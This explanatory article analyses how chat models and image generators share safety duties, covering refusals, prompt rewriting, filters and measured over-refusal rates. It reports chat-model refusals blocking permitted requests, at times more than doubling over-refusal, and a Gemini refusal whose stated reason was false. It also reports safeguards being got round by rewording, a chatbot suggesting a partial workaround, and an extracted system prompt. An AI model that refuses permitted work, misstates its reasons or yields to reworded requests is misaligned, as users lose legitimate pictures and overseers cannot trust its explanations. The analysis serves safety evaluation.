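# Safety gaps between a chat model and the image generator it prompts

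## How a chat model and an image generator work as one system

A chatbot that makes pictures usually combines two models. The chat model is a language model that talks with the user and decides whether to request a picture. The image generator turns a written description (a prompt), and sometimes input images, into a picture. The division between the two models is easy to overlook because the user types into one window and gets one reply. It matters for safety because providers place refusals and filters on both sides of it, and these safeguards do not all use the same information.

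OpenAI adopted this arrangement in October 2023, when it added its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. In March 2025 it made a generator built into its GPT-4o model the default. ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026, version 2.5 in September and version 2.6 in November. By then, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people were making 4 billion images a week with the company's products. Much of what outsiders know about the safeguards comes from OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's risks, its protections and the tests the company ran.

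### From a message to a picture

OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a user who asks for an image of a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The chat model (gpt-6-astra in the late-2026 version of the example) receives this message together with the rest of the conversation. It can reply in words, or it can call the image generator as a tool by writing a structured request, which the surrounding software carries out.

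If the chat model calls the tool, it writes a new prompt instead of forwarding the user's sentence. In the documentation's sample result, the new prompt specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf, which the user's wording had left slightly open. The chat model also adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is warm, neither of which the user requested. Replacing the user's words in this way is prompt rewriting, and the point at which the chat model passes on the new prompt is the handoff.

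A prompt check, which is a classifier or another model, then reads the text and any input images and can block the request before generation. If the request passes, the generator makes the picture. An image check then examines the picture, and the user sees it only if it passes. Developers receive a block as an error. OpenAI's guide *Image generation* explains that the error may label the stage of the block as "input", "output" or, rarely, "unknown". A refusal by the chat model looks different, because the model answers in words and sends no image request.

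The second message in the same guide's example is "Now make it look realistic". It doesn't mention the cat, otter or scarf, so a model needs the earlier exchange to understand it. The chat model has that exchange and can then request a new picture or an edit of the old one.

The chat model rewrites users' prompts partly because of how OpenAI trained DALL·E 3. Captions on the internet tend to be short, and many are wrong. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues describe building a captioning model to write long, detailed descriptions of the training images. They then trained DALL·E 3 on a mixture of 95 percent synthetic captions and 5 percent original ones. A generator trained this way does best with prompts that resemble its training captions, and few users write like that. So the team had GPT-4, the chat model of the time, expand short prompts into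 long ones. For example, it turned "A bird scaring a scarecrow" into a scene with a sunlit field, a piercing call and tattered clothing. OpenAI also uses the rewriting step to enforce its content rules.

Other providers have built similar systems. According to xAI's *Image Generation Tool* documentation, the company's chat model, Grok, decides when to call the image tool and writes the prompt itself. In one of xAI's examples, Grok leaves a request for a corgi surfing a big wave in the style of a Japanese woodblock print almost unchanged. In another, the user asks for a poster celebrating the most recent World Cup winner. Grok searches the web for the team and writes the prompt from what it finds, so the prompt contains a fact the user never typed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a comparable "thinking" mode that can use reasoning and live web search before it produces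 an image.

### The system as a formula

A little notation makes it easier to say where something went wrong. Let c be the conversation so far. The chat model R turns c into either a refusal or a prompt p, so that p = R(c) whenever it does not refuse. The prompt check F either passes or blocks p. The image generator G makes a picture, G(p), and the image check H either passes or blocks that picture. For the whole system S:

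**S(c) = G(p), if R(c) is a prompt p, F passes p, and H passes G(p)**

**S(c) = no picture, in every other case**

A forbidden picture therefore reaches the user only if R writes a prompt, F passes it, G draws something that breaks the rules, and H passes the result. The probability of all this is a product:

**P(R writes a prompt) × P(F passes it, given that R wrote it) × P(G breaks the rules, given that F passed it) × P(H passes the picture, given everything before)**

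The "given" clauses are important because a request that gets past R is more likely than average to sound innocent, and an innocent-sounding prompt is also more likely to get past F. Testing each part alone and multiplying the error rates can therefore make the system look safer than it is.

The formula simplifies the system in several ways. G is partly random, so the same prompt can give a harmless picture on one run and a forbidden one on the next. When the user wants an edit, G and F also receive input images. The line from R to H is not always one-way. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that when the system detected a sexually suggestive picture, it could send the prompt back to the generator and steer the second attempt away from such content.

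Developers can also send a prompt straight to OpenAI's or xAI's image models without a chat model in between. OpenAI still filters the prompt and the picture in this case, but there is no chat model to refuse or rewrite the prompt. OpenAI had outside testers try DALL·E 3 both through ChatGPT and through the direct developer interface, and warned that the two sometimes had different protections and could give different results. A failure rate measured on the generator alone therefore can't be taken as the chatbot's failure rate.

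### What each part receives

| Part | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model (R) | The whole conversation: the user's messages, its own replies, uploaded and earlier images, and search results if it has a search tool | Refuse, answer in words, or write a prompt |
| Prompt check (F) | Depends on the system: the chat messages, or the text and images sent to the generator | Block before generation |
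| Image generator (G) | The prompt and any input images; in some designs, more of the conversation | Make a picture |
| Image check (H) | The finished picture, and possibly the prompt | Block before the user sees the picture |
| User | The conversation and the final result | Ask again, or ask for changes |

The row for the prompt check is the least settled. In its DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI describes its input classifiers as identifying violations in "messages between ChatGPT and our users". Read literally, this means they check the user's message c, not the rewritten prompt p. Such a check would miss any detail that rewriting adds, and it may block a request over a forbidden name even when rewriting removes the name and the final prompt is fine. The card also mentions blocklists of forbidden terms but doesn't specify whether they apply to the user's words or to the rewritten prompt.

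OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) gives a more exact description, which fits F(p) much better than the 2023 wording does. The chat model is the first line of defence and can decline to start image generation. After the tool call, text and image classifiers can block the prompt and stop the tool from producing anything.

By September 2026, OpenAI had two layers of checks before generation. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes policy checks by a language model before the request goes to the image model. A "safety reasoning model", trained to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt, then examines all text and images supplied to the image tool. It also examines the finished picture, so F and H now partly rely on the same model, and a blind spot in it could affect both. OpenAI classes the first layer under "upstream refusals", but a separate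 model that reads and blocks a request does the job of a prompt check, whereas a chat-model refusal is the chat model's own decision not to request the picture. OpenAI's labels do not always distinguish the two, which makes it hard to compare system cards from year to year.

### Separate and native generators

GPT-4 talked with the user and wrote prompts, and DALL·E 3, a separate model, turned them into images by diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, using the prompt at each step, until a picture remains. An autoregressive model instead produces a picture as a sequence of small coded pieces called tokens, predicting each one from the prompt and the tokens before it, much as a language model predicts the next word.

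GPT-4o image generation is autoregressive, and OpenAI calls it "natively embedded within ChatGPT". In practice, according to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the generator can use the text and images already in the chat, including uploaded pictures, and can keep a video-game character looking the same over several rounds of changes. One demonstration picture from the launch shows a whiteboard, and OpenAI wrote out the whiteboard's text in the picture's description. The text describes a proposal to model p(text, pixels, sound), the joint probability of words, images and audio, with "one big autoregressive transformer" (a transformer is the type of neural network used in today's language models). The proposal begins with "Suppose", so it is better evidence of the general idea than of the finished product.

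Even when a single model both chats and draws, the system can still use a separate call to request an image. The GPT-4o addendum describes a call to an image generation tool, with the chat model able to refuse before the call and classifiers able to block after it. The system needs a signal that the next output should be a picture rather than text, and the call provides it. The call also gives the provider a fixed place to inspect a request before using computing power on it, and it lets developers choose the generator independently of the chat model.

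In OpenAI's current products, a developer names one model for the conversation and another for the image, for example gpt-6-astra with either of two versions of gpt-image-2.5, and pays for the chat model's tokens on top of the image costs. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many providers' models, lets any chat model write a description and by default sends it to OpenAI's gpt-image-2.6-flare. The image generators that OpenAI now sells to developers can therefore take prompts from other companies' chat models, whatever "native" means for the inner workings of GPT-4o.

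If "native" means that the generator draws on the conversation (c) as well as the prompt (p), the picture is G(p, c) rather than G(p), and a check that reads only p has less information than the generator. The September 2026 monitor should close that gap if, as OpenAI states, it receives everything the generator receives. Outside developers can read the rewritten prompt, but in such a system the prompt may not fully explain the picture.

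### Counting mistakes

A check can fail by letting a violation through or by stopping something harmless. Recall is the share of violating items that a check catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the rules. Over-refusal means that the chat model or a check refuses a request that the provider's policy allows.

Suppose 1,000 requests reach a prompt check and 100 of them break the rules. The check flags 120 requests, and 90 of those are real violations. Its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90 percent, and its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75 percent. The other 30 flagged requests were among the 900 permitted ones, so the over-refusal rate is 30 out of 900, or about 3.3 percent.

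Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 requests break the rules. The same check catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 33 of the 990 permitted ones. Recall and the over-refusal rate have not changed, but precision has dropped to 9 out of 42, about 21 percent. Precision depends heavily on how common violations are, so precision measured on a test set full of forbidden requests is a poor guide to how many innocent users the check will wrongly flag.

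Providers can tune a safety classifier to miss fewer cases by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. For GPT-4o, OpenAI built a classifier to detect realistic images of children among uploaded pictures and tuned it to label doubtful cases as "child". Its recall was 97 percent and its precision 80 percent, so it labeled some young-looking adults as children. That trade-off is reasonable for child safety but would be harder to defend in a check for, say, political satire.

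Recall for a prompt check needs careful reading because it depends on the images that prompts produce. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI starts with generated images that an automated grader found to violate policy, then calculates the share that would have been caught by the prompt check, by the image check, and by at least one of the two. In the notation above, recall for F is the probability that F blocks p, given that G(p) breaks the rules. To measure it, testers need the picture that a blocked prompt would have produced. The calculation excludes prompts that sound terrible but yield harmless images.

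The grader in that test is a judge, meaning the classifier, model or person that decides whether an output breaks the rules. Judges matter just as much in red-teaming, where testers try to make a system break its rules in order to find weaknesses. Red-teaming studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as producing forbidden output. Some studies count each attempt separately, while others count a request as a success if any of several attempts works, so two teams can test the same system and publish very different rates.

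## Refusals by the chat model before an image is requested

The chat model has the first chance to stop a forbidden picture. If it refuses, the provider uses no computing power to generate the picture and doesn't have to rely on later checks to catch it.

The chat model can also consider the rest of the conversation when deciding whether to refuse. OpenAI's March 2025 policy for GPT-4o image generation allowed users to create hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context, provided the picture didn't clearly praise an extremist agenda. A teacher preparing a lesson on the 1930s and an extremist recruiter might both want a poster with a swastika, and the final prompts could be nearly identical. Earlier messages may reveal the user's purpose, but users can lie about it, and OpenAI conceded that some bullying would be apparent only to the person it targets.

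A chat model can explain its refusal and tailor its response to the request. When a filter blocks a developer's request instead, OpenAI's guide recommends that most apps show users a generic message. The error may include a coarse label such as "harassment", but it doesn't include the classifier's scores. The guide's sample code responds to a blocked request for a poster humiliating a coworker by suggesting that the user remove the abusive language, but a developer had to write that hint in advance. A chat model could decline to insult the coworker and offer a joke poster about office life that targets nobody.

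The main weakness of these refusals is that the chat model judges a description before any picture exists. OpenAI met the same problem while training an image check for DALL·E 3. The team first labeled training images by whether a text moderation tool had flagged their prompts, assuming the pictures would closely match the text. Some flagged prompts had produced harmless pictures, so the team had to clean the labels. A chat model can likewise refuse a request because of alarming words when the picture would have been harmless. It can also approve an innocent description that leads to a forbidden picture.

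### The same edit under two descriptions

Whether a chatbot refuses an edit can depend on how the edit is described. *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the Guardian asked four chatbots to alter AI-generated portraits. Google's Gemini at first declined to remove a woman's hijab, saying it couldn't alter real people without their permission. The testers then asked it to change the woman's general look, and Gemini produced a new picture of her without the hijab.

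Gemini's stated reason doesn't fit what happened, because the portrait showed no real person and the new wording didn't supply anyone's permission. A chat model generates its explanation the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so users can't assume that the explanation identifies the rule behind a refusal.

ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had a different problem. Both removed the hijab when asked directly but refused to remove a dress. ChatGPT distinguished changing a head covering from exposing a person's body, although it acknowledged that removing a headscarf can violate someone's privacy or religious practice. Both chatbots were fairly consistent in refusing nudity, and the dispute is over whether nudity is the right threshold. Grok also suggested alternatives to removing the dress, including changing it to underwear, and such suggestions can partly undo a refusal.

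Tech Times UK doesn't report how many times the newspaper tried each request. The tests show that these failures can happen, but not how often, and they used no photographs of real women. For edits, OpenAI's Images 2.5 safeguards include analyzing the input picture and the prompt together. This should make the check depend less on how the user describes the change, but it would stop a user from removing a hijab only if the policy treated that as a violation.

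### Public figures in DALL·E 3

OpenAI's tests of DALL·E 3 give a rough idea of how much the chat model contributed to safety within a complete system. In 2023 the company wanted to prevent all pictures of public figures. A trial of an early version with more than 100,000 requests produced about 3,500 images containing public figures, some of whom users hadn't named. OpenAI responded with chat-model refusals, a longer blocklist and an image check for public figures. The chat model also replaced some names with general descriptions.

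For the first test, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts requesting images of public figures. A classifier detected faces in the resulting images, GPT-4 with vision identified the faces, and people reviewed the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5 percent of the early version's images and in none of the launch version's.

That result reveals little about chat-model refusals alone, because OpenAI had changed several safeguards at once. The percentages also exclude refused prompts, because they cover only generated images. Finding no public figures in a sample of this size doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If 0.6 percent of images contained a public figure, a sample of 500 would still contain none about one time in twenty.

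The second test used 500 prompts from the trial that OpenAI had already found likely to produce public figures. These came from real use and tended to ask for public figures less explicitly. The launch version handled them as follows:

| Result | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused | 29.0% |
| The system produced an image of a public figure | 0.7% |
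| The system produced an image without a public figure | 36.5% |

ChatGPT stopped about a third of a difficult set of prompts and sent the other 66.2 percent to the image component. That component, which included the image check, refused 29.0 percent of the full set, or about 44 percent of the prompts it received. Of the requests that yielded a picture, about 1.9 percent showed a public figure.

OpenAI didn't report over-refusal or how many of the refused prompts would have produced an image of a public figure without the refusal. Some of the prompts may have only hinted at a celebrity, and the system might otherwise have turned them into harmless images that didn't depict a specific person.

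Whether a refusal is a mistake also depends on the policy in force. In March 2025, OpenAI ended its blanket block on images of adult public figures and let people opt out of being depicted. A refusal to draw a politician that was correct in 2023 could therefore be an over-refusal two years later.

### Safety and over-refusal in GPT-4o

The March 2025 addendum isolates the chat model's contribution much better. OpenAI reported results with only the prompt and image checks, and then with chat-model refusals added. It used three sets of tests:

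- **Human red-teaming:** Outside testers from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network and the data company Scale AI tried to get around the safeguards. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test.
- **Automated red-teaming:** OpenAI generated thousands of synthetic conversations to probe each part of its policy, some of them with uploaded images.
- **Real-world scenarios:** OpenAI used text prompts meant to reflect the requests its product receives.

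OpenAI published the share of results without each kind of failure. The failure rates in the table below are 100 percent minus those shares.

| Test set | Unsafe, checks only | Unsafe, with chat-model refusals | Over-refusal, checks only | Over-refusal, with chat-model refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red-teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
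| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human red-teaming set, chat-model refusals eliminated about a third of the unsafe results that the other checks had missed, but over-refusal more than doubled. The trade-off was worse on the automated set, where unsafe results fell by 0.6 percentage points and over-refusal rose by 6.9. On the real-world set, both changes were only 0.3 points.

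These figures measure what the chat model adds to the other checks. It may also have refused many forbidden requests that the prompt check or image check would have stopped anyway, so the small improvement doesn't mean that the chat model is bad at recognizing forbidden requests. OpenAI published no results for chat-model refusals alone.

The real-world set has the highest unsafe rate, 6.8 percent, which is surprising because nobody designed its prompts to defeat the safeguards. This rate can't be applied to ordinary ChatGPT images, because OpenAI drew the examples from across its safety categories and did not report how many prompts there were or what share asked for something forbidden. The set also consisted of text prompts, so the chat model may have had little earlier conversation to use.

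The number of people wrongly refused for each unsafe picture prevented depends on what users ask for. Let v be the share of requests that seek forbidden content. Suppose that the unsafe rate covers only those requests and the over-refusal rate covers only permitted ones. The addendum doesn't specify this, but under that assumption:

**extra over-refusals per unsafe picture prevented = [rise in over-refusal rate × (1 − v)] ÷ [fall in unsafe rate × v]**

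If half the requests seek forbidden content, the human red-teaming figures imply about five extra over-refusals for each unsafe picture prevented (8.5 ÷ 1.6). In the real-world figures, both rates changed by 0.3 points, so if one request in 100 seeks forbidden content, there are 99 extra over-refusals for each unsafe picture prevented. The published rates are too coarsely rounded for this to be more than an illustration, but a tiny rise in over-refusal can affect many people when most requests are innocent.

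How many needless refusals are acceptable depends on the harm being prevented. Ninety-nine would be easy to justify if the chat model also prevented one sexual image of a child, but much harder if it prevented only one overly gory film poster. An overall rate hides this difference, so OpenAI's results by category are more useful for deciding where the chat model should be strict.

| Category and test set | Examples | Unsafe, before → after adding refusals | Over-refusal, before → after adding refusals |
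|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, abusive or hateful: human | 1,266 | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful: automated | 1,627 | 4.1% → 3.2% | 11.1% → 17.9% |
| Erotic: human | 364 | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| Erotic: automated | 927 | 1.0% → 0.8% | 12.5% → 14.1% |
| Instructions for illicit activities: human | 25 | 0.1% → 0.1% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Instructions for illicit activities: automated | 309 | 2.8% → 2.3% | 2.6% → 5.2% |

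The largest changes in both directions involve violent, abusive and hateful images. In the human set, refusals cut unsafe results by nearly half, but the system then refused about one in five permitted requests. OpenAI's policy probably explains part of this. It generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional work, and OpenAI acknowledged that bullying is hard to separate from self-deprecating humor. Requests for permitted and forbidden battle scenes can use mostly the same words, and the chat model has to decide before there is an image to check.

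For erotic content, the other checks had already stopped most violations, so refusals had fewer left to stop. The human set for illicit instructions is too small to conclude much from.

Joanne Jang, who led model behavior at OpenAI, argued for taking over-refusal seriously in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), which she wrote the week the GPT-4o generator launched. She gave the example of an earlier model refusing to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavier was inherently offensive. Jang also argued that companies can always imagine a worst case but easily overlook the value of pictures that people never get to make. That is a good reason to measure over-refusal, though it doesn't settle how much to accept. On the violent-image tests, loosening the chat model's refusals without improving the other checks would have let more forbidden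 pictures through.

### How OpenAI's description of the first layer changed

The chat model's role is harder to trace in OpenAI's later system cards. According to the 2023 card, ChatGPT's existing safeguards made it refuse to write image prompts "in some contexts". In March 2025, OpenAI still had the chat model refuse requests and attributed its refusals to safety training.

OpenAI's description of upstream refusals changed in April 2026. Under the heading "Upstream Refusals", the Images 2.0 card describes safety classifiers that evaluate a request before it goes to the image model. The Images 2.5 card keeps the heading but describes policy checks by a language model. A classifier usually assigns a request to fixed categories, while a language model can read a written policy and apply it to the request. The newer card refers to "special-purpose safety prompts" where the older one had "safety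 text classifiers".

The provider can revise a separate check without retraining the chat model, and can use it with several chat models. But neither 2026 card specifies whether the check reads the whole conversation, and when a separate model blocks a request, the user may not get a useful explanation.

The chat model may still refuse requests despite the change in wording. Under OpenAI's tool guide, it still decides when and how to generate an image. The company may have moved most policy decisions to a separate model, or it may have left ordinary chat-model refusals out of the cards. In the thinking mode of Images 2.0, the system may also turn a forbidden request into a safe one instead of refusing it.

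The published tests changed as well. Neither 2026 card compares results with and without chat-model refusals, and neither reports over-refusal. OpenAI designed the prompts in the cards' main safety tests to produce forbidden images, so a useless system that refused every request would show no unsafe images.

### Chatbot and developer access compared

The same image generator can have different safeguards because a developer's direct request skips the chat model. In OpenAI's DALL·E 3 test, ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent of prompts for public figures. If developers had sent those prompts directly, they would have gone to whatever filters guarded that route. Developers can still send requests either directly or through a chat model, according to OpenAI's current documentation.

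When OpenAI released the GPT-4o image generator to developers as gpt-image-1, it said in the launch announcement that the safety guardrails were the same as ChatGPT's. Direct requests skip the chat model, so for them this can be true only of the prompt and image checks. If those checks were the same, the "checks only" columns in the first GPT-4o table roughly estimate the results of direct access. On the human red-teaming set, developers would have received more unsafe images than ChatGPT users (4.5 percent against 2.9) and fewer needless refusals (5.9 percent against 14.4).

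Developers can also adjust the checks. The default moderation setting, "auto", is meant to limit some potentially age-inappropriate content, and "low" filters less strictly. A publisher of horror games, for instance, may legitimately need pictures that would be unsuitable in a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI may require an organization to verify its identity before using the image models, which gives the company some control over who gets access.

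Adding a chat model doesn't guarantee the same refusals as in ChatGPT. Developers can choose among several chat models, which may differ in how readily they refuse. OpenAI also lets developers require the chat model to call the image tool. The model then can't answer in words alone, though it still writes the prompt and the later checks still apply.

In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several users complain that the developer interface is stricter than ChatGPT, blocking images that ChatGPT made from the same text. Another participant hadn't encountered the problem. These reports are anecdotal, and the original complaint was about a block after generation, so it has little bearing on chat-model refusals. The results may have differed because ChatGPT rewrote the prompt, the two routes used different thresholds, or the generator produced a different image.

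A controlled comparison would send the same requests through both routes many times and count the unsafe images and over-refusals from each. Researchers can no longer do this with the older models through OpenAI's developer interface, because OpenAI retired DALL·E 3 in May 2026 and shut down gpt-image-1 in October.

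## Rewriting the prompt as a safety measure

When the chat model doesn't refuse, it writes a prompt. Providers use this step to add detail, because a generator trained on long captions draws better from long prompts, and to enforce rules by removing or changing things they don't want in the picture. OpenAI's documentation for DALL·E 3 gave both reasons in a sentence that a user quoted in *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a thread on the company's forum. Microsoft offered DALL·E 3 through its own cloud service, and its *What is prompt transformation?* also gives safety and quality as the step's purposes.

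Rewriting appeals to providers because it can remove the one forbidden element from a request and still give the user most of the picture, whereas a filter can only pass or block the whole request.

Adding detail to a prompt can conflict with keeping a celebrity out of the picture. When a user requests a celebrity, the chat model would add detail by describing the person's face, build and clothes, but the generator may then draw the celebrity. To prevent this, the chat model has to leave out most of that description, and the user gets a picture of a stranger.

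Rewriting can also hide evidence from later checks. In Microsoft's service, the content filter checks the rewritten prompt, so it can catch a violation that the rewriter introduced but never receives a name that the rewriter removed.

### The rules for DALL·E 3

According to OpenAI's 2023 system card, ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, described branded objects generically, and gave specific attributes to people the user had not described. OpenAI calls adding such attributes "grounding". Its example compares "A cat dancing to music" with "An orange cat dancing to calypso music", which produces a quite different picture because it specifies details the generator would otherwise fill in.

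When a prompt didn't specify people's appearance, DALL·E 3 mostly drew people who looked white, young and female. So OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that a bare request, such as one for a portrait of a veterinarian, would lead to prompts describing a wider range of people.

The fullest account of the rules comes from outside the company. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces what appear to be ChatGPT's written instructions for using the generator. OpenAI had not confirmed them, but the site got the same text from different accounts, which would be unlikely if the chat model had made it up. The main rules were:

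| What the user asks for | What the chat model should write |
|---|---|
| A public figure | A generic description that reveals only gender and physique, with "politician" in place of "president" |
| The style of an artist active in the last 100 years | Three adjectives for the style, an art movement or era, and the artist's main medium |
| People of no stated background | The descent and gender of each person, in direct terms |
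| Anything at all | A detailed paragraph of more than three sentences |

Some of the rules were hard to reconcile. One barred the chat model from creating images of public figures and required it to recommend other ideas. Another required it to replace the name silently and carry on, even if the user had asked it not to change the prompt. Depending on which rule the chat model followed, a user who asked for a senator might get a refusal or a picture of somebody else. There was also an exception for names that would appear only as text in the picture.

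### One rewriting step or two

Written rules work only if the chat model follows them. OpenAI tested this for its rules on describing people, comparing the original instructions with the tuned ones. It also tried adding a second language model that rewrote ChatGPT's prompt once more before the handoff. The card gives these scores:

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewriting | Second rewriting by GPT-4 | Second rewriting by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
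|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Tuning the instructions raised the score by 3.2 points, and then adding a second step raised it by another 11.3 or 13.1. Even with the original instructions, a two-step system scored well above the tuned one-step system. But a second step makes every user wait for another model to finish, and OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone, at 64.0, citing latency, performance and user experience.

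The scores combine accuracy on several subtasks that represent OpenAI's ideal behavior, and the company warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. A score of 64.0 therefore doesn't mean ChatGPT handled 64 percent of prompts correctly. The test also covered descriptions of people, so it doesn't show that a second step would have prevented more violent or sexual pictures.

Outside tests found gaps consistent with a system that followed its rules only some of the time. In March and April 2024, Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a group of rich people", and the rewritten prompt called for a diverse group (*Rendering misrepresentation*, 2024). When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity. The published instructions may explain the difference, since they allowed the word "diverse" only for groups of more than three people. But the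 instructions don't account for the results for "a successful person", where the chat model should have specified the person's descent and gender. None of the 20 rewritten prompts did, and all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be a young white man.

The generator didn't always follow the rewritten prompt either. Of 20 pictures made from the request for a group of rich people, slightly fewer than half showed some variety of skin tones within the group. The generator's training data still affects what it draws when the prompt has been rewritten.

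### Changed meanings and invented people

OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change what a user meant, and that early versions of the system added too many attributes. In one of the card's examples, adding "Japanese" to a prompt for an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed the blurred scenery behind him as well as his appearance. In another, the prompt asked for an indoor concert with a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. Describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt did not specify her ethnicity. Describing him as African did not have the same effect on her. An attribute meant for one person can unpredictably affect other parts of the picture.

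In the oddest example, the original prompt described a kingdom of tiny potato kings, and the rewritten prompt added two humans among the potato citizens, a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. The published instructions told the chat model to adjust only human descriptions, but the original scene had no humans.

An image generator can draw a public figure even after the rewriter removes the name from the prompt. One of the card's test prompts asked for LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby, and the modified version asked for "a professional basketball player" instead. OpenAI lists it among cases in which the early version sometimes drew public figures whom the prompt hadn't named. The rewriter had followed its rules, but the generator had been trained on so many pictures of famous players that a generic one could come out looking like one of them. OpenAI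 tested the launch version with several safeguards combined, so the tests don't measure how well name removal works alone.

Users had little control over the rewriting. The forum user who complained about unwanted changes had explicitly asked the system not to revise the prompt, but it did so anyway. Researchers had the same problem in December 2023, when they wanted to compare DALL·E 3 with and without rewriting in an experiment on 2,059 people. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes how they tried to suppress the rewriting with a hidden message that told the model to leave each prompt unchanged.

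### Google's pause of Gemini's pictures of people

The best-known failure that people attribute to prompt rewriting may have had another cause. In February 2024, Google added an image feature to its Gemini chatbot, built on its Imagen 2 generator. Users soon posted Gemini's pictures of racially diverse American founding fathers and German soldiers of 1943. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people about three weeks after the launch.

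Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He added that, over time, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. He did not mention prompt rewriting. "Tuning" could refer to written instructions, further training of a model, or the way the system chose which pictures to display.

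Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) inferred that Gemini "seems" to insert terms for race and gender into prompts, citing similar behavior in OpenAI's and Meta's products and a user who said that Gemini had described the practice. The comparison with other products is more persuasive than the user's report, because a chatbot's description of its own workings is weak evidence. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* treated the rewriting as fact.

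Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post (2024) two possible explanations for the pictures that users posted. Google might have been adding terms to prompts without showing users, or it might have generated more pictures than it displayed and ranked those with darker-skinned people higher. Changing the rewriting instructions would fix only the first. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

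It is also unclear how widespread the problem was. Before the pause, a Post reporter asked Gemini for pictures of an engineer, a teacher and several other kinds of people, and got white people each time. So Gemini did not diversify every picture.

Rewriting is a plausible explanation, but Google's account neither confirms nor rules it out. Either way, a rule that suits a request for someone walking a dog can produce a factual error when the request concerns a particular time and place. The published DALL·E 3 instructions could have led to similar errors because they had no explicit exception for historical scenes, although they did require the chat model to keep its choices "grounded in reality" and to leave fictional characters' origins alone.

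### Copyrighted characters

Fictional characters make a good test of rewriting because it is fairly easy to tell whether Mario is in a picture. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tested 50 popular characters. They simulated OpenAI's rewriting step by giving GPT-4 the instructions that researchers had extracted from DALL·E, then sent the rewritten prompts to openly available generators, mainly Playground v2.5. They used GPT-4V, a vision model, to check whether each character appeared, and a second measure to estimate whether the picture kept the character's general traits, such as being a cartoon mouse.

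When the prompt contained the character's name, the generator produced about 30 of the 50 characters. Rewriting the prompt cut that roughly in half, to about 14. The score for general traits rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.80, probably because the rewritten prompts were more detailed. But an image can score well on this measure and still disappoint someone who wanted Mickey Mouse and got a different cartoon mouse.

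The rewritten prompt for Mario shows why so many characters survived rewriting. GPT-4 removed his name but still asked for a middle-aged man of Italian descent, inspired by classic video games, with a bushy mustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Across the test, failed rewrites contained more of the words that commonly appear beside a character's name in image captions (0.67 of the top five on average, against 0.39 in successful ones). This difference reflects the conflict between the two jobs, since the details that keep a picture close to the user's request are often the ones that identify the character.

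He and colleagues got better results by adding a negative prompt, a list of things for the generator to avoid. With a negative prompt, a diffusion model makes two predictions at each step about which noise to remove and combines them, as Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, set out:

**combined prediction = ω × (prediction from the prompt) + (1 − ω) × (prediction from the negative prompt)**

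At the usual setting, ω = 7.5, the negative prompt has a weight of −6.5 and steers the image away from the terms it contains. A negative prompt with the character's name and ten associated keywords cut the number of characters generated from about 30 to 21 on its own, and to about 4 when combined with rewriting. The score for general traits stayed at 0.81. The combination also cut the number to between 2 and 5 on three other image generators, but a video generator still produced 11.

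The system can put a character's name in the negative prompt only if it knows which character the user has in mind, and He and colleagues assumed that it did. DALL·E 3 didn't let users set negative prompts. GPT-4V was 82.5 percent accurate as a judge, so a count as low as 4 in 50 is uncertain.

In December 2025, Sarna and colleagues at the insurer Munich Re tested the same 50 characters on three open generators, using human judges. They added an instruction to make the character original and legally distinct. On the oldest generator, Stable Diffusion 2, this cut infringing pictures by 85 percent even though the prompt still named the character, a larger reduction than rewriting alone achieved. On Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt, the same instruction cut them by only about 8 to 10 percent. The team suspects that larger models have memorized the characters more thoroughly. Combining rewriting,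 a negative prompt and the extra instruction reduced infringement by as much as 98 percent, although Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt still produced some infringing pictures.

### Rewriting only the risky prompts

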